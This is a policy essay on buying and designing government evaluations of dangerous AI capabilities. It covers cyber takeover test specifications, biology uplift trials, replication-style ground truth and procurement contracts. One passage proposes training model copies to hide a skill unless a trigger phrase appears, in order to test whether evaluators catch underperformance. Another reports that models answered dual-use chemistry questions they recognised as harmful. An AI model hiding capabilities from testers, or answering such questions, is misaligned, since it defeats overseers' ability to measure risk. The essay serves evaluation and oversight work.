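Among the volunteers, the weighted poll did about a third better than the market. The volunteers and analysts did about equally well when both used a market, so much of the volunteers' advantage probably came from the weighted poll, and the analysts might have matched them by using it too. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of many methods after seeing the results, which can exaggerate a lead, although several other methods were almost as accurate.

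Volunteers with public information could match analysts with classified information, which is still striking. But the market may be a poor measure of how well analysts forecast in their own fields. The analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have treated the market as a game or a break from their own subjects. Christian Ruhl pointed out in a reply to Arb that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

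Tetlock has offered to bet his reputation that superforecasters beat the analysts in every year when a comparison was possible. He may be right, but much of the evidence is classified. The public evidence supports a narrower claim, that in one year the best way of combining volunteers' forecasts was about 35 percent more accurate than one internal market.

Policymakers mostly read written reports, so comparing the market with those might matter more to them. Stastny and Lehner attempted this with 41 reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). The reports rarely gave probabilities, so readers had to supply them. A reader might have to choose a number for a statement that a country would probably see widespread violence. The market appeared to be more accurate, but Mandel argued in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that it was too early to conclude this.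 Readers' average scores for the same reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who were better forecasters themselves also drew more accurate forecasts from the reports, so the scores partly reflected the readers' skill.

### Turning "assess cyber risk" into something that can be scored

An evaluation contract can have the same defect. Suppose a water ministry asks bidders to "assess the cyber risk" of a new AI model. One could review published research, another could test the model on hacking tasks, and a third could interview security experts. All three could conclude that the risk is "significant". The ministry would have no way to compare their work and no clear reason to act.

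The ministry should instead decide four things before bids arrive: the question, the metric, the comparison group and the result that would make it act. Suppose its main worry is a criminal with few skills who wants to take over the control system of a small water company. It could write the requirement like this:

| Part | ACE | The ministry's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this event happen by this date? | Can the model, working alone, take over a simulated water company's control server within eight hours and $500 of computing? |
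| Test material | About 100 questions a year, the same for every team | 60 simulated networks that no bidder has seen |
| Metric | Brier score, averaged over time | Share of networks where the model retrieves a string hidden on the control server, with one run per network |
| Comparison group | Unweighted average of a separate group of forecasters | The best model that anyone can already download, with the same time and computing budget and equal effort on its tools |
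| Number that matters | 20, 35, 50 and then more than 50 percent better than the average | At least 30 percent of networks, and at least 15 percentage points more than the comparison model |

A supplier can now estimate the cost of the work, and two suppliers who do it well should get similar answers. The requirement lets suppliers choose their prompts and tools, much as IARPA left methods open. It is narrower than "cyber risk", and the ministry should say so when it reports the result, because a model that fails this test might still be very good at writing fraudulent emails. A trial with human users would be closer to the ministry's threat model, but slower and more expensive.

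The comparison model matters because a criminal can already use it. If the new model gains control of 40 percent of the networks and the old one 38 percent, the danger is real, but most of it already exists. Restricting the new model would achieve little, and the ministry should spend its money on protecting water companies. If the old model gains control of only 5 percent, restricting the new one could help a great deal.

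The ministry should have someone other than the supplier test the comparison model, as IARPA did in ACE when it had its own test team recruit the comparison group. A supplier that tested both models could make the new one look more dangerous by putting less effort into testing the old one. The two teams would need similar budgets and skills, or part of the measured difference between the models would come from differences between the teams.

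ACE's percentage improvements are a poor fit for this kind of test. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of networks is 100 percent better than one that succeeds on 1 percent, but neither would help a criminal much. The ministry needs both the success rate and the gap in percentage points.

It should then write down what it will do in each case:

- **Below 15 percent:** take no action until the next major model, provided that the supplier met the contract's standards for elicitation.
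- **From 15 to just under 30 percent:** test the model on another 100 networks before deciding.
- **At least 30 percent, and at least 15 points above the comparison model:** warn water companies and ask the developer to restrict help with hacking.
- **At least 30 percent, but with a smaller gap:** warn water companies and pay for better defenses.

The middle band allows for luck. If the model's true success rate on such networks is 30 percent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of scoring below 15 percent on 60 of them, assuming the results are independent. But a score of 25 percent would be quite likely, so the ministry shouldn't treat it as reassuring. One reason to require a gap of 15 points is that a smaller one could easily arise by chance with only 60 networks.

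The ministry has to choose the threshold by judgment, because no statistical method can show that 30 percent is right. A criminal with a 30 percent chance of breaking into each of ten similar companies would have about a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one, and would spend at most $5,000 on computing. Some officials might reasonably want a threshold of 10 percent, while others might want a higher one because real companies may have staff who notice an attack. They should agree on the threshold before they know the score.

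If the ministry fixes all this early, it may choose a bad metric when bidders know of a better one. It can reduce that risk by publishing a draft and inviting comments before it asks for bids. IARPA briefed potential bidders on ACE before it issued the final solicitation, and between the two it dropped its plan to let teams choose their own questions. The ministry should also say when it will review the numbers. Good Judgment passed a four-year target in one year, and AI models may pass a threshold just as quickly.

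Finally, the contract should require raw results for both models on every network. Anyone who later prefers another comparison can then calculate it instead of relying on a percentage from a newspaper column.

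## Find a ground truth for harms that must not occur

The water ministry wants to know whether criminals will take over real water companies with a model's help. It can't count those takeovers in advance, but it can count how many simulated networks the model takes over. Without a ground truth, a known correct answer to check test results against, the ministry can measure success on its test precisely and still not know whether that success predicts harm.

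Research programs have found ground truth in three ways. IARPA's forecasting tournament waited for events to settle its questions. TrojAI's test team planted backdoors in AI models, so it knew which models had them. DARPA's SCORE program, which rated the reliability of published research, paid scientists to find out how reliable a sample of that research was.

None of these methods works directly for a catastrophe caused with AI help. A government can't stage an epidemic, and every case in a paid sample would be an attack. Waiting to see whether an attack happens is unacceptable, and it might not settle the question, because a year without one could mean either that the model is harmless or that nobody tried.

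SCORE is still a useful precedent. Its question was too expensive to answer in every case, so it had to rely on cheap judgments and check some of them.

### How SCORE bought its answers

The Defense Department wanted to use social science in its planning, but many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the study. Adam Russell, a DARPA program manager, wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, according to The New York Times (2026). DARPA's *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence* (2018), the solicitation for the program, asked for software that would give each claim a confidence score, a number for how likely it was to hold up. The main check was replication, running a study again as similarly as possible with a new sample.

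DARPA divided the work among three kinds of team and barred any organization from joining more than one kind.

| Team | Task | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect claims and test some of them | 3,000 claims a year; at least 200 tested in each 18-month phase |
| Experts | Collect human judgments of each claim | 3,000 articles a year; at least 80 percent accuracy against the tests |
| Algorithms | Score claims automatically | Under 30 minutes per claim; 95 percent overlap with the best human method |

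A separate test-and-evaluation team helped judge whether the tested claims were representative. The tests covered only a small share of the claims, so they could support the scores for the rest only if the tested and untested claims were alike.

The program started in 2019, and its main results came out in April 2026. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a sample of claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals. The nonprofit center coordinated the replications. One expert team, repliCATS, used structured group discussion, and another, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. Three more teams built automated systems.

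*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports completed replications for 164 papers. Of these, 49 percent succeeded by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Small samples don't explain most of the failures, since the typical replication had an over 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

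Even these answers depended on how a successful replication was defined. The researchers applied 13 definitions, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The sample was also less random than planned, because teams tended to pick studies they had the time, money and skills to repeat. They started work on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. Psychology made up 25 percent of the eligible papers but 35 percent of the completed replications. Nobody knows whether the studies that were too expensive to repeat are more or less reliable.

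The human judges did fairly well. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports median accuracy of 73 percent for Replication Markets and 68 percent for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science gives 76 and 78 percent, using the best measure for each team. All four figures are below DARPA's target of 80 percent. However, the paper checked the judges against only 37 replications, so its figures have a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

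The three machine systems did worse. They matched the overall pattern of human scores modestly well but failed to tell replicable claims from the rest, according to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*. This may be partly because DARPA had asked the algorithm teams to match the best human scores, which were plentiful, rather than the replication results, which were scarce. A system can learn to give high and low scores about as often as experts do without learning which claims deserve them. A government could have the same problem if it treats expert ratings as the truth when it develops a cheaper test.

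### A competition to predict the answers

The Center for Open Science then used unpublished SCORE results to run a public competition in automated prediction, funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams rated 132 claims from 0 to 1 for their chance of replicating. All ten teams had better Brier scores than randomly generated ratings, but they all scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent on every claim.

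| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | Not given |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, the organizers released the first round's answers so that teams could train on them, and the predictions became much more informative. The Center for Open Science still wanted scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relied on such systems. In the third round, nearly half the teams did worse than the constant forecast again. The center notes that the new claims came from a different project, on health behavior, and that fewer of them replicated (46 percent, against 52 and 55 percent earlier). There were only 41 claims, so luck may also have affected the results.

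A buyer of AI evaluations should compare any predictor of danger with a trivial one, such as one that gives every model the same rating. The buyer should also expect a predictor that works on one kind of task to do worse on another.

### Harmless proxy tasks

An evaluation buyer has four main substitutes for ground truth. The cost figures for benchmarks and trials below come from METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator.

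| Substitute | What it measures | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless proxy tasks | Whether a model can do safe work that needs similar skills | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two biology benchmarks | That the model could do the harmful task, or help a person do it |
| Human uplift trials | How much a model helps people with a proxy task | $1.9 million for one large laboratory trial | That the result holds for other people, newer models and the harmful task |
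| Expert comparison | How experts rate a plan, or how a model performs against experts | Mainly the experts' time | That the experts are right, or that beating them on a test matters in practice |
| Models built with or without a known capability | Whether an evaluator can detect the capability | Training several models and evaluating each one | That the evaluator would detect a capability nobody planted |

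A proxy task replaces the dangerous part of a job with something safe. In cybersecurity the proxy can be very close to the original, because breaking into a dummy server takes many of the same steps as breaking into a real one. The gap is wider in biology, where most benchmarks consist of questions on a screen. A model can answer those without showing that anyone could do the work by hand.

If a model fails a proxy task that is easier than the real one, that is fairly reassuring, provided the evaluator tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Success is harder to interpret. METR notes that companies could once point out that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but models now beat experts on most of them. Those benchmarks can no longer rule out the danger, but they don't show that it exists either.

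Someone still has to judge how success on a proxy changes the risk of a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when forecasters imagined a new laboratory trial in which 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. A fivefold improvement on the proxy roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. The forecasters also disagreed widely about the initial risk. A quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter at 1 percent or more.

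### Trials with human volunteers

An uplift trial comes closer to the question, because it tests what people can do with a model. Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial whose outcome Parry's forecasters had tried to predict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on problems on a computer.

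| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Task | Up to eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Comparison | Internet and AI against internet only | Internet and AI against internet only |
| Main result | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks with AI, 5 of 76 without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
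| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely to succeed | 2.63 to 6.87 times as accurate |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Participants received no technical instruction and had to work out which materials to use. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

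AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

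The computer-based trial left out manual skill, which may explain much of the difference. It was also less tightly controlled. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the test questions online. Zhang and colleagues report that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A trial can therefore understate what a more skilled user could do.

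Both trials used models from 2025, so the laboratory result is no reassurance about the models of late 2026. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment, the company already treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. The assessment now focuses on whether a model could replace experts or greatly speed up their work. Trials of that are harder to run because, as METR points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

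### How many volunteers are enough

Suppose that 10 percent of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with the internet alone, and a health ministry wants to know whether a model raises this to 20 percent. By convention, it accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the model makes no difference, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

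n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. The middle term reflects how much results vary by luck, and the last term is the square of the rise that the ministry wants to detect. The trial therefore needs about 400 people in total. It would need far more to detect a smaller effect, such as about 680 people in each group for a rise from 10 to 15 percent.

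Suppose the ministry can afford only 30 people per group, and three succeed in each. The measured uplift is zero, but the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the model could still have doubled the success rate. If the model does raise the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size has less than a 20 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

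With 200 people per group and 10 percent success in both, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The ministry could reasonably rule out a rise to 20 percent, but not a rise to 15. The supplier should report the whole confidence interval, because the ministry can learn very little from "no significant uplift" alone.

Even if none of 30 people with the model succeeded, the true success rate could be almost 10 percent, which might be alarming if thousands of people had access to the model.

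Hong and colleagues ran into this problem despite careful planning. They expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group was enough to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks were much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot with a few dozen people might have revealed this before the main trial.

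A developer can also present a weak result as reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, a new AI model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3 with planning a biological attack. The report acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and included a major outlier, but it concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and comparing two models can't by itself show whether either helps more than an internet search.

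Stricter statistical rules can make such misses more common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent for new claims that AI causes an effect. In the ministry's example, the study would then need about 330 people per group instead of about 200. If the ministry kept the smaller groups, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. That might be the wrong choice for a government that would rather investigate a harmless model than overlook a dangerous one.

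*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior rather than seek statistical power. This makes sense for a first study, when nobody knows where people get stuck. But a ministry that has promised to act at a certain threshold needs a numerical estimate of uplift. It can get more out of a limited sample by recording progress at every step, as Hong and colleagues did, because many more people will finish the early steps than the whole task.

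The laboratory trial cost about $12,000 per participant, so a trial with 400 people might cost about $5 million at the same rate. The real figure would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed, according to METR. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and the trial took four people more than a year.

### Expert comparison

Experts can grade a written plan without anyone carrying it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that used this method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with little relevant training wrote plans with or without a model's help, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study measured separately whether the model helped people write a new plan and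 whether it helped them improve an existing one.

The experts rated some instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as those written by an expert. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Without the comparison group, the high ratings might have looked like evidence of uplift in every category.

With this method, nobody learns whether the experts' grades are right. SCORE's judges were wrong in roughly three cases out of ten, which the program could discover only because it had paid for replications. The virologists in Parry's survey also greatly overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial. A buyer could check its graders by having them grade plans for harmless laboratory projects, then paying someone to carry out a random sample. This would show whether the graders can recognize a workable plan, though perhaps not a workable attack.

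Evaluators also compare people or models directly with experts. In Zhang's trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices could replace them in a laboratory.

### Models with a known capability

A buyer can create a ground truth by testing the evaluator instead of the frontier model. Suppose it takes 20 copies of an openly available model and trains ten of them to write programs in an invented computer language. It gives the other ten the same amount of training on something unrelated. The evaluator receives all 20 without labels and has to identify which ones can program in the language. Because the language is new, the buyer can be confident about which models have the skill, and the skill itself is harmless.

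The buyer could make the exercise harder by training some copies to hide the skill unless a prompt contains a certain phrase. An evaluator who misses those copies might also miss a frontier model that underperforms in tests.

If the evaluator finds nine of the ten trained copies, it has missed 10 percent, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be above 40 percent. The buyer should either use more copies or use the exercise only to rule out poor evaluators. A planted skill may also be easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training, and an evaluator that is good at finding programming skills may be poor at finding biological ones. The exercise can show whether a report of "no capability found" deserves any trust, but not how dangerous a frontier model is.

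### Checking cheap tests against expensive ones

The closest equivalent to SCORE's method would be to run cheap proxy tests on every new model and large uplift trials on a few. METR suggests running these trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Two trials a year would provide few data points. SCORE had 37 replications for checking its human judges' accuracy, which was barely enough. A government would need more than 18 years to complete as many trials. It can learn faster by including several tasks and models in each trial, though every extra group of participants adds to the cost.

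This schedule also depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A company that has published the model for anyone to download can't take it back, so a government would need the trial results for those models before release.

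## Choose the contract and the number of suppliers

A government that has only days or weeks to test a model before its release needs suppliers already under contract. It also needs the right to use their tests and some freedom to change the work when a new model makes part of it pointless. How well it can meet these needs depends largely on the type of contract.

| Contract | Who defines the work | How the buyer judges bids | Who owns the test | Changing or stopping the work |
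|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agency announcement | The agency sets the problem and metrics; bidders choose methods | Mainly on scientific merit | Usually the supplier, with broad rights for the government | The agency can decline to fund the next phase |
| Services tender | The buyer, in a list of tasks | By published criteria, usually quality and price | Usually the buyer, if the contract provides for it | Large changes may require a new competition |
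| Cooperative research agreement | Both partners | Often without competing bids | Whoever the agreement names | Partners can renegotiate, but the government has no payment to withhold |
| Small direct contract | The buyer, often after talking to the supplier | By checking a single offer | Usually the buyer, if the contract provides for it | The contract soon ends anyway |

Lawyers can negotiate exceptions to most of this, but each form suits a different situation. US rules reserve broad agency announcements for research, so these announcements suit a government that knows which risk it is worried about but has no good test for it. Once a test exists, running it on ten more models is a service, and a tender will probably get a better price. A cooperative agreement makes sense when the partner has its own reasons to do the work. A small direct contract is best for a limited job that only one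 supplier can do.

IARPA's cyber-defense program, ReSCIND, shows how much control a research contract can give the buyer. IARPA committed only to phase 1. The later phases were options it could exercise at its sole discretion, depending on a team's performance, IARPA's priorities and the money available. It could drop a team simply by letting the contract run out. It could also revise the test methods at any time, whereas a contractor that had priced a fixed list of tasks would probably ask for more money to make such changes.

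This is harder on suppliers, who have to hire specialists for work that may end after 18 months. A government that uses such options should expect some good evaluators to charge more or not to bid.

### How IARPA writes its requirements

IARPA's December 2025 draft program description, *ARCADE*, is a more recent template. The program is for an AI assistant that helps engineers choose electronic components, and it runs for two six-month phases. The subject is harmless, but most of the clauses have an equivalent in an evaluation contract.

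| Clause | What ARCADE requires | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Share of data extracted correctly, search time, error in calculated answers | Success rate, cost per run, agreement between scorers |
| Deliverables | Source code, build scripts and instructions in months 5 and 11 | Tasks, scoring software and scaffold that another evaluator can run |
| Testing | A separate team uses test data that the performers never see and reports within a month | A separate team checks the test on models whose abilities it knows |
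| Data rights | No proprietary data that would stop the government from passing on the results | No test items that only the supplier may use |
| New models | Ability to replace the underlying language model is "highly desirable" | The test works on the next developer's model without a rebuild |

The draft lists what IARPA will measure but sets no targets, so a bidder can't tell how good its software has to be. ReSCIND set precise targets. For example, its phase 2 defenses had to halve the number of goals that attackers completed, with an effect size of at least 0.5, and phase 3 raised the required effect size to 0.7.

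One of ARCADE's metrics would even reward mistakes. IARPA defines "quality adjusted throughput" as the average time to add a document, multiplied by one minus the share of required fields that the software gets wrong. If two systems both take 10 seconds per document, one that gets 10 percent of the fields wrong scores 9, and one that gets half of them wrong scores 5. If a shorter time is better, as it is elsewhere in the draft, the less accurate system gets the better score. IARPA should have divided by that term instead of multiplying, though it did call the metrics preliminary and encourage bidders to suggest others. An evaluation buyer should test every formula on a few invented results.

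ARCADE is one of the five programs in IARPA's Emerging Technology Accelerator. Bidders first send a short white paper and write a full proposal only if IARPA invites one, according to a summary of the Department of the Interior's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), the solicitation for all five. The criteria are scientific merit, relevance to IARPA's mission, and realistic staffing and resources. Projects run for 12 to 18 months, and continued funding depends on performance, according to a listing of the Department of the Interior's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026).

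The other-transaction agreements for these programs are meant to be faster than ordinary contracts and easier for commercial firms to enter. A project can qualify if non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost or, Smith notes, if a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part. The second option would help the many AI evaluators that are nonprofits with little money of their own to contribute.

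In August, IARPA (2026) opened an even faster route called the Solutions Marketplace. A supplier submits a video pitch of up to five minutes, and a panel with members from government, industry and universities rates it. Technical merit counts for 45 percent of the rating and impact on intelligence work for 30 percent. IARPA aims to give results within 30 days of the end of each monthly round. For 24 months after IARPA approves a pitch, intelligence agencies can negotiate a contract with that supplier without holding another competition.

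The marketplace covers ways to benchmark and attack AI security products, so an agency could use it to find an evaluator quickly. But pitches can't contain proprietary or classified material, so the panel has to rate a test without seeing its most sensitive parts. Approval means experts found the idea promising, but the agency still has to check that the test works.

### The European Commission's tender

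The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) is probably the largest public purchase of AI evaluations with published terms. The Commission wanted outside help to monitor compliance with the AI Act and to assess risks from general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total value as €9,080,000. The Commission split the work into six lots, and bidders could compete for any of them. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement support, gives the value of each lot.

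| Lot | What it covers | Value | Confirmed suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Help with cyber attacks | €2 million | None confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive AI | €1.8 million | None confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not confirmed |
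| 5 | Wider social risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | None confirmed |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None confirmed |

The first five lots involve similar tasks of varying scope. The contractor holds workshops with the Commission's AI Office to work out how the harm could happen and at what threshold the Commission should worry. It builds new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and adapts existing public ones. It also writes a standard procedure and a report template, and regularly briefs the AI Office on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. The contract is more flexible than a fixed list of tasks because the Commission can also order complex evaluations when it needs them, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

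The sixth lot is for software that the other tests could run on. It makes sense to buy this once, because five contractors who each built their own would duplicate the work and produce results that were hard to compare.

The notice describes the tender's tasks but not its award criteria. SamuelK warns that standard consultants with little AI expertise often win such tenders because they know the paperwork. SamuelK's employer helps organizations bid, so it has an interest in this warning, but the warning is plausible. SamuelK advises organizations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner and says every bidder needs at least one significant earlier project. Many good evaluators would struggle to meet those conditions alone.

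Specialists won Lot 1 by bidding together. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. SecureBio contributes expertise in biological threats, and SaferAI contributes expertise in risk modeling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for engineering.

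The consortium will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio plans to contribute its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threats those don't cover (SecureBio, 2026). It will also give the tests to human experts, so that the AI Office has a baseline for the models' scores.

The budget is small for this much work. Lot 1 is worth about €600,000 a year, which six organizations share. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, nearly as much as the whole lot. The consortium can probably afford good benchmarks and some red-teaming, but a large trial with human volunteers would need more money.

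The process was also slow. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and FAR.AI announced its selection more than five months later. That would be far too long if the Commission were waiting to test a particular model. A three-year contract with on-demand work avoids most of this problem if the Commission signs the contract before it needs a result.

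### Scale AI and DualChem

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced a cooperative research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI. The agreement's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate research or to cause harm.

Scale and the government divided the work according to what each knew. The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government experts advised on the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts wrote the questions for Scale, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale has kept the data private.

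*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50 percent of its questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 percent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a model and 48 percent with one. The models often identified a question as having a possible harmful use but answered it anyway.

The rise from 32 to 48 percent is substantial, but it measures how well people answer questions, not whether they can make anything. The participants also had chemistry degrees, so the result doesn't show how much a complete novice would gain. For a government, the benchmark is probably most useful for comparing models and finding weak safeguards.

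CAISSI got the benchmark without paying Scale, because such agreements bar payment. But it had little leverage over the schedule, and the first benchmark took 20 months. In return, Scale presumably gets experience and publicity. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, which sounds like a bid for future work.

Neither Sehwag nor FedScoop specifies who owns the questions or whether Scale may use them for other customers. A government entering this kind of agreement should settle both points in writing before anyone drafts a question.

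SecureBio describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from the American center, but it gives no value for that award.

### Small direct contracts in Britain

Britain's AISI has used a direct contract to get an outside review of how it assesses risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), a notice from the institute's parent department, records a payment of £63,542.92 to Paris-based SaferAI for the review. The department did not advertise the work and received one offer. The notice weights quality and price equally, but the weighting had little effect because there was only one bidder.

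This is a cheap way to get a second opinion on an evaluator. But the only reason in the notice for skipping a competition is "absence of competition for technical reasons." That may be true, since few organizations assess the risks of frontier AI. The department should still have explained what SaferAI could do that others couldn't, because without competing bids, taxpayers have no other prices to compare.

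A larger British contract was for a report rather than tests. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 award to deliver the next International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. AISI provides the report's secretariat, and the supplier's job was to find and recruit the experts. Stotles' *International Resource*, a listing on a site that tracks public contracts, names the supplier as Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

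Mila had already worked on the two previous reports. DSIT announced its plan on 23 April 2025 and published the award on 19 May, less than four weeks later. It could move that fast partly because it already knew which supplier it wanted. But the same supplier may then win every time, because no other supplier has had a chance to gain the experience.

### Who owns the test

Research agencies and evaluation buyers want almost opposite ownership terms. IARPA wants its results to spread, so in ReSCIND it asked for "unlimited rights" in everything the teams delivered. These rights let the government use, change and publish the material, and allow others to do the same. IARPA also planned to release much of the experimental data to scientists, and it required the teams to plan for publishing the data behind their papers.

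Those terms would not protect a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose a health ministry buys 100 chemistry questions with unlimited rights. It can run them on any model or give them to a second evaluator. But the supplier may still own the questions and could sell them to a developer, who might train a model on them. The test would then no longer reliably measure that model's abilities. The ministry needs exclusive use of the questions as well as unlimited rights.

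The Commission dealt with this by requiring new tools to be private to it. It can't do the same for a test that a supplier already owns and shares with others, such as SecureBio's. A buyer of such a test needs to know about any restrictions before it signs. IARPA made ReSCIND bidders list all the software and data they would deliver with restrictions, and justify each restriction. For data that a bidder had partly paid for itself, IARPA wanted at least "government purpose rights." These would let the government give the data to a rival contractor but not use it commercially, and they would become unlimited after five years.

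A sensible division for an evaluation contract might look like this:

| Material | Who should own it | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, tasks and answers | The buyer, exclusively | The supplier deletes its copies when the contract ends |
| Tests the supplier already had | The supplier | The buyer may run them on any model and let a second evaluator repeat the runs |
| Scaffold and prompts | The supplier | The buyer gets a working copy to rerun the evaluation |
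| Logs and raw scores | The buyer | The supplier may publish only what the buyer approves |

A supplier will charge more for questions that it can't resell. The higher price is usually worth paying for questions that reveal a dangerous skill, but perhaps not for general software, which improves when many people use it. The buyer should also keep the right to replace parts of the test, because they can stop being useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models.

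### One supplier or several

The European tender has six lots, each covering a different question. The Commission chose one consortium for the weapons lot. If that consortium reports that a model can't help with a chemical attack, the Commission will have no other supplier's result to compare it with.

In IARPA's forecasting tournament, one of five teams did far better than the others. If IARPA had picked a single team at random, it would have had an 80 percent chance of missing the winner, and it might then have concluded that the yearly targets were unrealistic.

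Parallel teams are even more useful in an AI evaluation, because a weak evaluator makes a model look safe. They also protect the buyer if one supplier goes bankrupt, loses key staff or raises its prices. If two competent teams get very different results on the same tasks, the buyer learns that at least one result depends heavily on the team's method.

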